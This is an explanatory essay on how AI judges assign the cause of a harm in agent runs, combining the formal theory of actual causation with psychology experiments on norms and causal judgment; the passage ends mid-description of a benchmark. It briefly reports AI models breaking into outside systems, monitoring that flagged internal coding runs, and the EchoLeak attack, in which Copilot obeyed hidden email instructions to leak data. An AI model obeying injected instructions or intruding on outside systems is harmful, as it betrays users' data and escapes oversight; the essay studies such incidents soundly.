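# How AI judges decide whether an agent caused a harm

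## What it means to say that an agent caused a harm

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database connection. Agents now often work in teams and alongside people, so when something goes wrong, several parties have usually contributed. In one invented example, a planning agent tells a coding agent to clear out the old customer data, and the coding agent writes a command that deletes the entire customer table. A human operator, who has to approve the command, does so without reading it, and the data are lost. The engineers who maintain the coding agent blame the instruction. The planner's developers reply that no competent coder would have read it that way. Both groups blame the operator, who answers that the software should never have proposed such a command.

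They all have the facts right but disagree about which of those facts was the cause. Developers increasingly put that question to another model, called an AI judge, which reads the record of an agent's actions and gives a verdict on them, such as which step caused a failure.

### What the judge reads and who uses the verdict

A run is one attempt at a task by an agent or a team of agents, recorded step by step. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists four kinds of information in each step: the agent's reasoning, the response or action it proposes, the action it takes, and what the environment returns. In the example of the deleted table, the record contains the planner's message, the coding agent's reasoning about what counted as old, the command, the click and the database's reply. Real runs are much longer. Agents that fix software bugs often take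 more than 40 steps, and a wrong decision at step 7 may only become visible at step 50.

Even a full record does not always show what an agent did or why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says developers should keep the prompts, the outside material the agent read, its reasoning and the logs of the code that connects the model to its tools. It notes that snapshots from a browsing agent may still not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data policy in an earlier session. The agent's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, even though it looks like the best evidence of why the agent acted.

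How much this matters depends on the judge. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents the simplest kind as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing being evaluated (here the run), C is any context supplied with it, and ŷ is the verdict. Such a judge cannot find out whether a backup of the customer table exists if the run never mentions one. An agentic judge can query the database or repeat a step before it decides.

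Debugging is the most obvious use. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had people mark the critical failure step in 170 failed runs and built a system in which a judge looks for that step automatically. For monitoring, OpenAI's system covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. For incident review, Anthropic ran an agentic search of 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. The search at first missed one of the four cases now known, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

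Verdicts are also used in training. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method in which a judge compares a successful run with failed ones and picks the shortest stretch that avoids a recurring failure. The model receives extra reward for that stretch. A mistaken verdict therefore affects the next version of the agent, rather than just wasting an engineer's time as it would in debugging.

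### The but-for test and where it fails

Most modern definitions of a cause start from the but-for test, which is standard in law. Under this test, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test concerns actual causes, meaning events that brought about a particular outcome on a particular occasion. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses smoking to distinguish these from general causes. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim, while the claim that David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer last year is about an actual cause. AI judges deal almost entirely with the second kind of claim.

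In the case of the customer table, the imprecise instruction, the command and the approval all pass the test, so it doesn't single out one of them as the cause. With a precise instruction, the coding agent would have deleted only the old rows. Without the command, there would have been nothing to approve, and without the approval, the command would not have run.

In other cases the test gives the wrong answer. Halpern describes a forest fire with two possible sources, a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. If the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, they are joint causes: they produce the outcome only together, and each passes the but-for test. If either would have been enough alone, they are redundant causes, and neither passes, since the forest would have burned anyway. A fire with two sufficient sources then has no cause at all. (The literature calls the first structure conjunctive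 and the second disjunctive.)

A single setting can determine whether two actions are joint or redundant causes. Suppose two operators review the deletion command and both approve it. If the system requires both approvals, they are joint causes of the loss. If it requires only one, they are redundant causes, and each operator can truthfully say that refusing would not have prevented the loss.

Pre-emption is harder still. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the test. Yet nearly everyone would call her throw, and not Billy's, the cause.

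### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 that keeps the but-for idea and repairs it. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in the 2015 paper. It starts from a causal model M, which is a list of variables together with equations for how each depends on the others. The context u fixes everything that comes from outside the model. The notation (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in that model and context, and [X ← x′] means that someone sets X to the value x′ by hand and lets the remaining equations run. X may be one variable or several. In the 2015 version, X = x is an actual cause of the outcome φ if three conditions hold:

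- **AC1.** (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The candidate cause and the outcome both really happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set of variables W, with actual values w, and some other value x′ for X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. If one changes the candidate and holds certain other facts as they actually were, the outcome disappears.
- **AC3.** X is minimal: no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2. Otherwise dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would count as a cause of a fire.

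When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause remains a cause. Holding variables in W fixed can add causes that the but-for test misses. In the bottle case, one can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit anything, and if Suzy's throw is then removed, the bottle stays whole.

The same thing can happen to the customer table. Suppose a faulty clean-up job was due to delete the same table an hour later. The coding agent issues the command (C = 1), the operator approves it (A = 1), and the clean-up job is on the schedule (J = 1). Two more variables describe the mechanism. E is whether the command executes, and H is whether the clean-up job deletes the table, which it can do only if the table is still there. L is whether the table is gone the next morning.

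- E = C ∧ A
- H = J ∧ ¬E
- L = E ∨ H

The actual values are E = 1, H = 0 and L = 1. Without either the command or the approval, the job would still have deleted the table. Without the job, the command would have deleted it. No event passes the but-for test, so by that test nothing caused the deletion.

Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, we can hold H at its actual value of 0, because the job did not in fact delete anything. If C is then set to 0, E and L are also 0, so the command is a cause. The same steps with A in place of C show that the approval is a cause. The job is not a cause, because E is still 1 when J is set to 0, and the table is lost whichever other variables are held at their actual values. If the planner's vague instruction is added as a variable V, with C = V, it is a third cause by the same reasoning as the command.

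That matches what most people would want to say about the clean-up job. Redundant causes with no order between them are harder to handle. If one approval is enough and two operators give it, the 2015 version treats the two clicks together as the cause and each click as only "part of" it, whereas the earlier versions call each click a cause. Halpern sees merit in both results and admits that he knows of no convincing way to prove any definition right.

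In an earlier paper, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) stresses that the definition yields causes only relative to a model, a catch he treats as an advantage. Two people can accept the definition, build slightly different models of the same events, and reach opposite verdicts without either making an error. If a model has no variable for smoking, smoking can never be the cause of a cancer in that model. Similarly, if the record of a run has no entry for the permission settings, or for the 300 other commands the operator approved that day, an AI judge will probably not count them among the causes.

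### From several causes to one

Both the but-for test and its successor usually return more than one cause, as they should, because most harms need several things to go wrong. Ezell and colleagues analyse EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The attacker put the email in an inbox that Copilot could read. The software around the model did not filter the email or the reply. The model either failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests or recognised them and complied. Different people can act on each of these causes, so an investigator who wants to prevent the next incident has good reason to record all of them.

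Asking for *the* cause of a harm calls for causal selection, which means picking out one of several contributing events as "the" cause. AC1 to AC3 don't determine which event to pick, so causal selection needs another rule.

Research on agent failures has adopted a selection rule. Failure attribution is the task of naming the agent and the step that caused a run to fail. Its usual target is the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write this as i* = min{i | Δᵢ = 1}, where Δᵢ is 1 if correcting step i rescues the run. The condition Δᵢ = 1 is a but-for test in which the action is corrected rather than removed, and "min" selects the earliest step that passes. Liao and colleagues say that several steps may pass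 and that they take the earliest because the benchmark's annotators did.

For the customer table, that rule picks the planner. The rule is a reasonable convention for someone who wants to repair a pipeline from the top, but it doesn't help when two independent errors would each have made the run fail, since correcting either one alone wouldn't prevent the failure. It also differs from what people generally do. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) summarises experiments in which people tend to pick later events, unless an earlier one set the course for what followed. People also favour actions over failures to act.

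Above all, people pick abnormal events as causes. An event can be abnormal because it breaks a statistical norm, which is what usually happens, or a prescriptive norm, which is what a rule, a duty or proper functioning requires. Events often break both, but if everyone in the office approves commands without reading them, the operator's click was statistically normal and still a breach of duty. A judge that looks for broken rules will pick the click as the cause, while one that looks for unusual events will overlook it.

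This preference may be more than a bias, since Halpern himself uses normality to handle some awkward cases. In one, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, although the assassin has already decided not to poison it. Under the 2015 definition, the antidote and the assassin's restraint jointly cause the victim's survival, which most people find odd. The definition avoids this result if it considers only alternatives at least as normal as what happened, because the alternative in which the victim dies requires a poisoning, which is less normal.

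Some AI judges are designed to favor broken rules as causes. The system of Barke and colleagues generates constraints that a correct run should satisfy, checks every step against them, and gives the judge a log of the violations. This is sensible for debugging, and they report that it locates steps 75% better on average than earlier methods. But the log omits any event that contributed to the failure without breaking a constraint, and the planner's vague but permissible instruction might well be such an event.

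### Cause, responsibility and blame

Part of the dispute over the customer table is about responsibility or blame, not causes. When the operator objects that the software should never have proposed the command, they do not deny that they approved it.

Responsibility is the degree to which an agent is answerable for an outcome, given its causal role, control and knowledge. Causation has no such degrees, since an event either is a cause or is not. In Halpern's example, a candidate wins an election 11–0. Under the version of the definition he uses there, each of the eleven voters is a cause of the victory. But each seems less responsible than one of the six winning voters in a 6–5 election, where any of the six could have changed the result by switching. Hana Chockler and Halpern defined a numerical measure of this difference. It depends only on the causal structure, so it captures only part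 of what "responsibility" ordinarily means.

Blame is moral criticism of an agent for an outcome, after taking into account any excuses and justifications. It depends heavily on what the agent knew or should have known. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and none of them knows which. Only the marksman with that rifle caused the death, but in Halpern's account all ten are equally to blame. Similarly, a doctor whose drug kills a patient is a cause of the death, but is perhaps not to blame at all if nobody could have known about the side effect.

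Experiments on how people assign blame fit this picture fairly well. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021) finds that people usually ask first whether the agent caused the event and then whether it acted intentionally. If it did, they consider its reasons. If it did not, they ask whether it could have prevented the outcome and whether it should have. The operator could easily have read the command and had a duty to, so the operator gets substantial blame even though nobody meant any harm. The claim that the operator could have prevented the outcome is weaker when there are three hundred prompts a day to review. It is less clear what these questions mean for the coding agent, but people do answer them about machines. Malle cites studies in which people granted human and machine agents different justifications in a moral dilemma and assigned blame accordingly.

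"Responsibility" is the most ambiguous of the three words. Malle notes that it can mean causality, obligation, the capacity for moral decisions or deserving blame, and that moral psychologists have nearly stopped using it for that reason. Research on failure attribution still uses it. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), a judge reads the run and infers "the responsible agent" along with the earliest decisive step. The test for being "the responsible agent" is purely causal, but a manager who sees that phrase next to an agent's or a colleague's name may read it in one of the other senses.

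### When informed people disagree

Clearer questions would resolve some disagreements. If one engineer is asking which step to fix and another is asking who should have known better, they can both be right about the customer table. But two people who agree on every fact and mean the same thing by "cause" may still disagree, because they include different variables in their models or give different weight to the broken rule and the unusual event. A split case is one where human verdicts divide with no clear majority.

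AI judges are usually graded against a single agreed label, which hides cases where experts disagree about the cause. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two expert reviewers classified ten incident reports, partly by cause, and disagreed on some of them. The reviewers then discussed their ratings until they agreed on one label for each, and the project scored eight models against those labels. On the causal questions, every model agreed with the final labels more often than the experts had initially agreed with each other. This is a good result for the models, though it covers only ten incidents. However, the final labels don't show where the experts first disagreed.

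AI judges disagree too. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* that judges from different model families named the same step in only 21 of 57 cases. *My FAULT* (2026) uses an agent's own diagnosis of its failures to decide which steps to penalise in training. In 82 of 300 failed runs, the most heavily penalised step was exactly the one an independent judge had marked. Some of these judges are surely wrong. But when informed people give different answers from the same facts, there may be no single right step, and it is unclear what an AI judge should say. It could give the most common answer, list every cause, or report the disagreement and the reasons for it. Most current systems allow none of this, because their output has room for only one agent and one step.

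## Two people take the last pens: how broken rules change judgments of cause

To find out how people choose among several causes, psychologists write short stories in which two people contribute equally to a problem but only one of them breaks a rule. The best-known story comes from an experiment that Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser published in 2008. The receptionist of a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors should buy their own. In practice both groups take pens, even though the receptionist keeps emailing everyone reminders of the rule. One Monday morning an assistant and Professor Smith meet at the desk, and each takes a pen. Later that day the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pen.

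The two actions are joint causes, since either person could have prevented the problem by leaving a pen behind. Neither did anything unusual for someone in their job, and the only difference between them is that one broke a rule.

Each participant rated one of two statements, "Professor Smith caused the problem" or "The administrative assistant caused the problem", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) reports a mean rating of 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant. Since the midpoint of the scale is 4, participants on average disagreed that the assistant caused the problem, even though the assistant took as many pens as the professor.

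The early evidence was thin. *Two types of typicality* (Sytsma, Livengood and Rose, 2012) points out that the debate rested on Knobe and Fraser's experiment and a 2009 follow-up by Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby. Both used undergraduates, in different countries, and one had only 18 participants. But later experiments support the basic finding. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) reports that when Jonathan Phillips and colleagues rewrote the story so that professors could take pens too, participants were significantly less inclined to say that Smith caused the problem.

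Roxborough and Cumby tested a version in which the rule and the custom conflicted. Assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors always took them even though they weren't supposed to. When both took a pen, the assistant was now the one doing something unusual, but the professor was still the one breaking a rule. Participants still tended to name the professor as the cause.

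### A rule for wires

Hitchcock and Knobe tested whether people say "caused" only because they disapprove of Smith and the question gives them no other way to express it. They wrote a story with no people in it. A machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch its battery at the same time, but either wire alone does no harm. The black wire is designed to touch the battery, and the red wire is supposed to stay elsewhere. One day both wires touch the battery, and the machine short-circuits.

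The questionnaire's 3,422 participants rated their agreement on the same seven-point scale. The mean was 4.9 for the claim that the red wire caused the short circuit and 2.7 for the black wire. The only "rule" here is a description of how the machine ought to work. The 327 participants who were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy also rated the red wire higher, with means of 5.3 for red and 3.5 for black, although one might have expected them to insist that both wires were equally necessary.

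In a second story on the questionnaire, breaking a rule leads to a good outcome. An intern wants to give a patient a new drug and needs two signatures. The pharmacist checks the stock and signs, as he should. The attending doctor also signs, although hospital policy is against using the drug for kidney problems because of its side effects. The patient recovers at once. Participants agreed more that the doctor's decision caused the recovery (mean 3.9) than that the pharmacist's did (mean 2.5). Nobody can blame the doctor for a recovery, so blame for the outcome can't explain the gap. Both means are below the midpoint, though, so on average participants disagreed that either decision caused the recovery. They may have thought the drug itself cured the patient.

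Readers of a written story have to imagine much of what happens, and they may treat even a wire as if it were to blame. In *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021) instead used short animations and asked about outcomes that had not happened yet. In each video, two balls collided and one rolled towards a goal, past a paddle that could redirect or block it. Participants first read either that the balls should not collide or that the paddle should behave differently from how it would in the video. The video stopped just before the ball reached the goal, and participants chose what would cause it to get there: the collision, the paddle, the shape of a tube along the way, or something else.

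In the first experiment, with 275 participants, people chose an event more often when it broke the stated rule in all three videos. Breaking the rule made the odds of choosing an event about 14 times as high in one video, but only 2.7 times as high in another. A second experiment, with 359 participants and four videos, gave ratios between 6 and 14. So the effect is robust, but its size depends a good deal on the scene.

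### When the other event matters

In *Causal superseding*, Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) found that when one of two joint causes violates a norm, people also judge the other to be less of a cause. In one of their stories, a motion detector goes off only if two people are in the room, and Suzy and Billy walk in together. Participants rated Suzy as less of a cause when Billy was not allowed in the room than when he was, though she did the same thing in both versions.

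Norms about how often things happen have the same effect. In one experiment, Alex wins a game if a coin lands heads *and* two dice total more than a set number. The coin lands heads and the dice total 12. Participants were less inclined to say that Alex won because of the coin flip when he needed more than 11, which was unlikely, than when he needed more than 2, which was almost certain.

Lawyers faced this problem long before psychologists did. Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues illustrate it in *Causal Supersession* with *Carter v. Towne*, an 1870 American case. A shopkeeper sold gunpowder to a child, whose mother and aunt then hid it where they knew the child could find it. The question was whether their carelessness meant the seller was no longer a cause of what followed.

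In other experiments, where several causes were each necessary, people judged every one of them fully responsible. *Causal superseding* therefore rejects the explanation that people divide a fixed amount of causation between Billy and Suzy, so that more for Billy leaves less for Suzy.

Superseding also depends on how the causes combine. If one person in the room is enough to set off the detector, Suzy and Billy are redundant causes, and Billy's breach no longer affects Suzy's rating. The same is true of the coin if either the coin or the dice alone would have been enough to win the game.

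### A measure of causal strength

Icard and colleagues proposed a formula that predicts all of these patterns and one more that nobody had looked for. It combines two properties of a candidate cause C. The first, necessity, is whether the outcome would have been absent without C, with the other facts as they actually were. The second, sufficiency, is whether C would still have brought about the outcome if the background had been somewhat different.

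They derive the formula from a procedure that people might follow in their heads. Someone imagines the situation many times. In each round, C happens with probability p, where p stands for how normal C is, whether by frequency or by the rules. If C does not happen in that round, the person checks necessity. If C does happen, they let the other events vary and check sufficiency. Each "yes" scores one point, and over many rounds the average score approaches

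strength = (1 − p) × necessity + p × sufficiency

An abnormal event is therefore judged mostly by whether the outcome needed it, and a normal event mostly by whether it was enough.

Let q be the normality of the other event. With joint causes, C is necessary, so its necessity is 1. It is sufficient only when the other event also happens, so its sufficiency is q. The strength of C is then (1 − p) + pq. With redundant causes, the other event would have produced the outcome anyway, so C has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1, and its strength is simply p. Suppose one event is abnormal, with a normality of 0.1, and the other is normal, with 0.9:

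| | Joint causes | Redundant causes |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the abnormal event (p = 0.1, q = 0.9) | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Strength of the normal event (p = 0.9, q = 0.1) | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 | 0.90 |

The first column shows the pen story, with Smith at 0.99 and the assistant at 0.19. Superseding follows from the same formula. A coin lands heads with a probability of 0.5, and two dice total more than 2 with a probability of 35/36, so the coin's strength in the "and" version of Alex's game is 0.99. If Alex needs more than 11, the probability of a successful roll drops to 1/36 and the coin's strength drops to 0.51. In the "or" version, the coin's strength is 0.5 for both thresholds, because the formula for that version does not include q, the probability of a successful roll.

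The second column shows the new prediction that, when causes are redundant, the event that breaks the norm should count as *less* of a cause. Icard and colleagues tested it with four stories about Billy and Suzy, including the motion detector and one in which their actions delete information from a computer network. Suzy always followed the rules, and Billy sometimes broke one. After exclusions, 426 people rated how much Billy caused the outcome. In a second experiment, 370 people rated events that were merely likely or unlikely.

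| Mean rating (1 to 7) | Joint causes | Redundant causes |
|---|---|---|
| Billy breaks a rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Billy keeps the rules | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Unlikely event | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| Likely event | 4.58 | 4.67 |

Both kinds of norm showed the reversal. If two operators each approve a deletion that needed only one approval, and one of them was not allowed to approve anything, the reversal implies that people would judge that operator to be less of a cause of the loss than the one who followed procedure. An incident reviewer would probably find that perverse and might blame the rule-breaker more anyway.

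The formula gets the directions right but not the sizes. If Suzy's normality is 0.9, then lowering Billy's from 0.9 to 0.1 raises his causal strength by only 0.08 when the causes are joint, but cuts it by 0.8 when they are redundant. In the experiment, the change was larger in the joint case (2.24 points) than in the redundant case (0.93). Icard and colleagues only claim to predict directions, and they did not test whether people imagine alternatives at random.

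The formula also implies that the two norms interact. Breaking a rule raises an event's strength from 0.91 to 0.99 when the other event is normal, but from 0.19 to 0.91 when the other event is abnormal. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues set out to test such predictions in *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*, and a larger study by the same group later found the interaction, both for moral rules and for rules about how machines should work.

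Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas have proposed a rival model that doesn't treat necessity and sufficiency separately. In it, people also imagine many alternatives, favouring those that are likely and those that are close to what happened. The strength of a cause is the correlation between cause and outcome across these imagined cases. In the model's simplest form, which leaves out the preference for closeness, the correlation is √(q(1 − p)/(1 − pq)) for joint causes and √(p(1 − q)/(p + q − pq)) for redundant ones.

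With values of 0.1 and 0.9, the abnormal event gets 0.94 and the normal one gets 0.10 when the causes are joint, and the two numbers swap when the causes are redundant. So both models produce the pen effect and its reversal. The correlation model also predicts the sizes of these effects better. When Billy breaks a rule and Suzy doesn't, his causal strength rises by 0.26 with joint causes and falls by 0.20 with redundant ones, so the change is correctly larger for joint causes.

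The models' predictions clearly differ for the "or" version of Alex's game. In the simple correlation model, the coin's strength is 0.12 if the dice were nearly certain to win and 0.97 if they were nearly certain to lose. The preference for cases close to what happened narrows that gap but does not close it. Kominsky and colleagues found no such difference in people's ratings, which favours the formula of Icard and colleagues. But the evidence is mixed, because an earlier version of the correlation model fitted a much finer-grained set of human ratings better than the other computational models did.

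### Three explanations

These formulas describe a pattern but don't establish why people show it. Hitchcock and Knobe start from the fact that people imagine only some of the ways things could have gone differently. In their example, a reviewer rejects a philosophy paper because it uses the word "and" more than three times on a page. The disappointed author immediately imagines what would have happened with a more ordinary reviewer, but not what would have happened if the reviewer had written a catchy pop song about the manuscript. In general, people imagine something normal in place of something abnormal, and rarely the reverse. Readers of the pen story therefore imagine Smith leaving the pens alone, notice that the problem disappears, and call Smith the cause. The problem would also disappear if the assistant went without a pen, but few people consider that alternative.

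Hitchcock and Knobe add that the habit is useful because it directs people to the part of a situation that is worth changing. Keeping professors away from the pens would enforce a reasonable rule, whereas keeping assistants away would inconvenience people who had followed the rule to make up for those who broke it. Moving the black wire would also prevent the short circuit, but it might create a new fault, since the designers assumed the wire would be there when they built the rest of the machine. Whether an AI judge should copy the habit for the same reason is a separate question.

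Mark Alicke's explanation, which he calls culpable control, is that people first want to blame someone and then exaggerate that person's causal role to justify it. In his 1992 experiment, a driver who is speeding home collides with another car. Some participants read that he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and others that he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine from them. Participants judged the driver with the cocaine to be more of a cause, even though what he was hiding didn't affect how the car handled. Justin Sytsma replied that it might affect how people imagine his driving. In his replications, participants also thought the driver with the cocaine was worse at driving, which is relevant to a crash.

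The remaining explanation concerns the meaning of "cause". Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann argue that the word is ambiguous, and that people who seem to be judging who caused the problem are often judging who is accountable for it. Sytsma goes further and thinks that accountability is part of what the word ordinarily means when people apply it to agents. If he is right, participants who name Smith are using the word correctly, and philosophers are using it in a special, purely descriptive sense.

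The blame explanation does not easily account for cases with nobody to blame, such as the wires, or nothing to blame anyone for, such as the patient's recovery. The reversal with redundant causes is even harder to explain this way. An urge to blame Billy should raise his rating when he breaks a rule, but his rating falls. Icard and colleagues do find one sign of such an urge. Among their joint-cause stories, the effect was smallest in the one with a good outcome, perhaps because people are reluctant to give a rule-breaker credit.

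In their fourth experiment, Henne and colleagues tried to separate norms from agency. Their 211 participants first watched five videos that taught them what usually happened. Half read that the balls obeyed the laws of physics. The other half read that people controlled the balls, which had smiley faces. This made participants more likely to say that one ball had hit the other on purpose, but it did not significantly change which event they chose as the cause, and they still favoured the unusual one. The result is evidence against the blame explanation, but it is not decisive. An interaction between agency and norms came fairly close to significance (p = 0.09), and with about 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

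Wires and paddles provide only limited evidence against the accountability reading. Nobody holds a wire to account, but participants in the same experiment rated the paddle as more "responsible" when its failure to move was unusual. Malle noted that "responsible" can mean mere causality, so the rating may only repeat the causal judgment, but it does show that people will apply the vocabulary of responsibility to a paddle. Experiments that direct people's attention to one alternative without mentioning any broken rule are better evidence against the ambiguity explanation. This changes people's causal judgments in the same way as a breach does, which is hard to explain if only the meaning of "cause" changes.

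The idea of a single scale of normality has its own difficulty with the pen case. Sytsma and colleagues separated what is usual for a group from what is usual for a particular person. When 151 people read versions in which taking pens was typical or untypical of assistants or professors as a group, the difference did not significantly affect their causal judgments. Personal habits did matter, but the effect was the opposite of what this view predicts. People were *more* likely to call someone the cause if that person habitually took pens.

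The effect was strong enough to outweigh the broken rule. In one version, Smith broke the rule but rarely took pens, while the assistant had permission and took them all the time, and participants rated the assistant as more of a cause than Smith. Readers might have assumed that a habitual taker had taken several pens that day, so Sytsma and colleagues rewrote the story to exclude that, and the effect remained. It also appeared in a final study with 760 people and 16 versions. In the formula of Icard and colleagues, a habit raises p, which should lower the strength of a joint cause. The finding fits Sytsma's view that someone who does a risky thing every day is more responsible for the eventual accident. Some of the clearest evidence that rare events attract causal judgments comes from dice and similar chance events, and people's habits may work differently.

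Both of these explanations have the most trouble with results involving rules that have nothing to do with the harm. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (Güver and Kneer, 2025) uses a story based on a real accident. Mark is smoking at a music festival. Lauren, who runs the special effects, launches coloured powder over the crowd without knowing that it can burn. Mark's cigarette ignites it, and several people are injured. In one version there is no rule. In the others, Mark violates a ban on smoking, violates a ban on going topless, or ignores a request that everyone wear a green cap so that the festival can break a world record.

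With 195 participants, each reading one version, the smoking ban had a large effect on how much people said Mark caused the injuries (1.01 standard deviations). The dress code (0.63) and the green cap (0.45) had smaller effects. The powder would still have ignited if Mark had worn a green cap, so imagining him in one gives people no reason to call him the cause. Sytsma's view has a similar problem, since going without a cap does not make anyone responsible for a fire. The urge to blame easily explains the result. People dislike Mark for ignoring what he was asked to do, and then exaggerate his part in the accident.

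Güver and Kneer then showed another 287 people two versions side by side, with and without a rule. The effects of the dress code and the cap nearly vanished (0.09 and 0.04), while the effect of the smoking ban only shrank to 0.70. So people seem to regard the influence of an irrelevant rule as a mistake once they can see it, but most still accept the influence of a relevant one. Blame probably explains some of what happens in the pen story, but it explains the wires and the redundant causes poorly. The experiments make more sense if several processes produce the same answer.

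### Failures to act, knowledge and order in time

Rules matter even more in stories about things that people fail to do, because without a rule, everyone who didn't act is a candidate cause. Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016), in *Cause by Omission and Norm*, discuss the standard example of a plant that dies because nobody in the world waters it. People single out whoever was supposed to water it. In a story that Knobe used in 2005, a factory machine breaks down because nobody oiled it, which was Lauren's job and not Jane's. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants gave Lauren a mean of 3.34 for causing the breakdown and Jane 0.37, although the two failures were mechanically identical. In some of the animations, too, it was the paddle's failure to move that broke the rule, and people readily chose that failure as the cause.

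An agent can also play a part in a harm by stopping someone else from preventing it. For example, Mike knocks over a bottle, Jack is about to catch it, and Peter gets in Jack's way. Mike's and Peter's actions both pass the but-for test for the spill, but *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* explains that most people call Mike more of a cause. As the title indicates, norms shift these judgments too. This fits the newer models, in which people imagine some alternatives more readily than others.

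The agent's knowledge also matters. Lara Kirfel and Jonathan Phillips found that people who unknowingly break a rule are not judged to be more of a cause than people who keep it. All of the explanations can account for this, since an unknowing breach may not strike people as abnormal and usually isn't blameworthy. Kirfel and Lagnado, in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, say such experiments often neglect agents' knowledge, and they control for it in their own.

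Not knowing that harm will follow is different from not knowing about the rule. Sytsma and colleagues describe a story in which a company's unstable mainframe crashes if two people log in at once, so a temporary policy allows logins only from the ground floor. Lauren logs in there just as Jane logs in from the second floor, and the system crashes. Although neither knew about the other, participants were significantly more likely to say that Jane caused the crash than that Lauren did.

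In the pen story the two actions are almost simultaneous, but in most real failures one event comes first. Henne and colleagues varied the order in their third experiment, with 365 participants, so that either the balls collided first or the paddle moved first. Participants favoured the more recent event as the cause, and also favoured the event that broke the rule. These preferences can conflict. In another experiment, two people performed the same action one after the other, and participants tended to call the later person the cause. That tendency almost disappeared when only the earlier person had broken a rule.

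### How much individuals differ

These averages hide a great deal of disagreement among participants. When Billy kept the rules in the joint-cause stories of Icard and colleagues, his mean rating was 3.37 on a seven-point scale, but the standard deviation was 2.11. Ratings spread evenly over all seven points would have had a standard deviation of 2. The mean therefore doesn't describe a typical participant. Some people firmly denied that Billy caused the outcome and others agreed that he did, though the story was explicit about what happened and how the causes combined. When he broke a rule, participants agreed only slightly more, with a standard deviation of 1.79. Differences between the averages for the four stories account for part of the spread, but they could not produce this much by themselves.

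Even a relevant rule does not change everyone's judgment of cause. When Güver and Kneer showed people the two festival stories side by side, about a third gave Mark the same causal rating whether or not smoking was banned. These people seem to have thought the ban had no bearing on whether his cigarette lit the powder. The share who gave identical ratings was more than 70% for the dress code and more than 80% for the green cap.

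People also disagree about which rules are worth keeping, and their causal judgments differ accordingly. Fiery Cushman, Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked participants what an action caused in morally contested cases such as abortion. Participants who opposed abortion gave different answers from those who supported abortion rights, even though both groups read the same facts.

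## The unoiled machine: language models on stories that divide people

Janet's job at a factory is to oil the machines. Kate, who works in human resources, also knows how to oil them, but it is not her responsibility if Janet doesn't. One day Janet forgets to oil an important machine. Kate notices and does not oil it either, and a few days later the machine breaks down. Did Kate's failure to oil it cause the breakdown?

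Zhang and colleagues use this story to explain a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) that tests whether language models judge causes as people do. "Yes" counts as the correct answer.

Many careful readers would say no. The but-for test supports the official answer, since oil from either woman would have saved the machine, so their failures were joint causes. But the test also counts everyone else who could have helped as a cause, as it does with the plant that nobody waters. In Knobe's very similar story about Lauren and Jane, participants hardly regarded Jane, who had no duty to act, as a cause. Kate's case may differ because she noticed the problem and left it. Readers may also understand the question differently. Kate and Janet can both be causes, but someone who thinks the question is about *the* cause will name Janet and say no to Kate.

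The label "yes" doesn't show how many people chose it. A model's "yes" isn't very informative either, because a model could get this story right by applying the but-for test and ignoring duties and knowledge. To find out whether the same factors influence models and people, researchers need many stories that vary those factors, and they need to know how many people gave each answer.

### A third of the stories split people

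*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collects 144 causal stories from 20 cognitive science papers, each with yes-or-no answers from 25 people. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy climbs on against the rules, and the horse breaks under their weight. Participants had to say whether Billy caused it to break.

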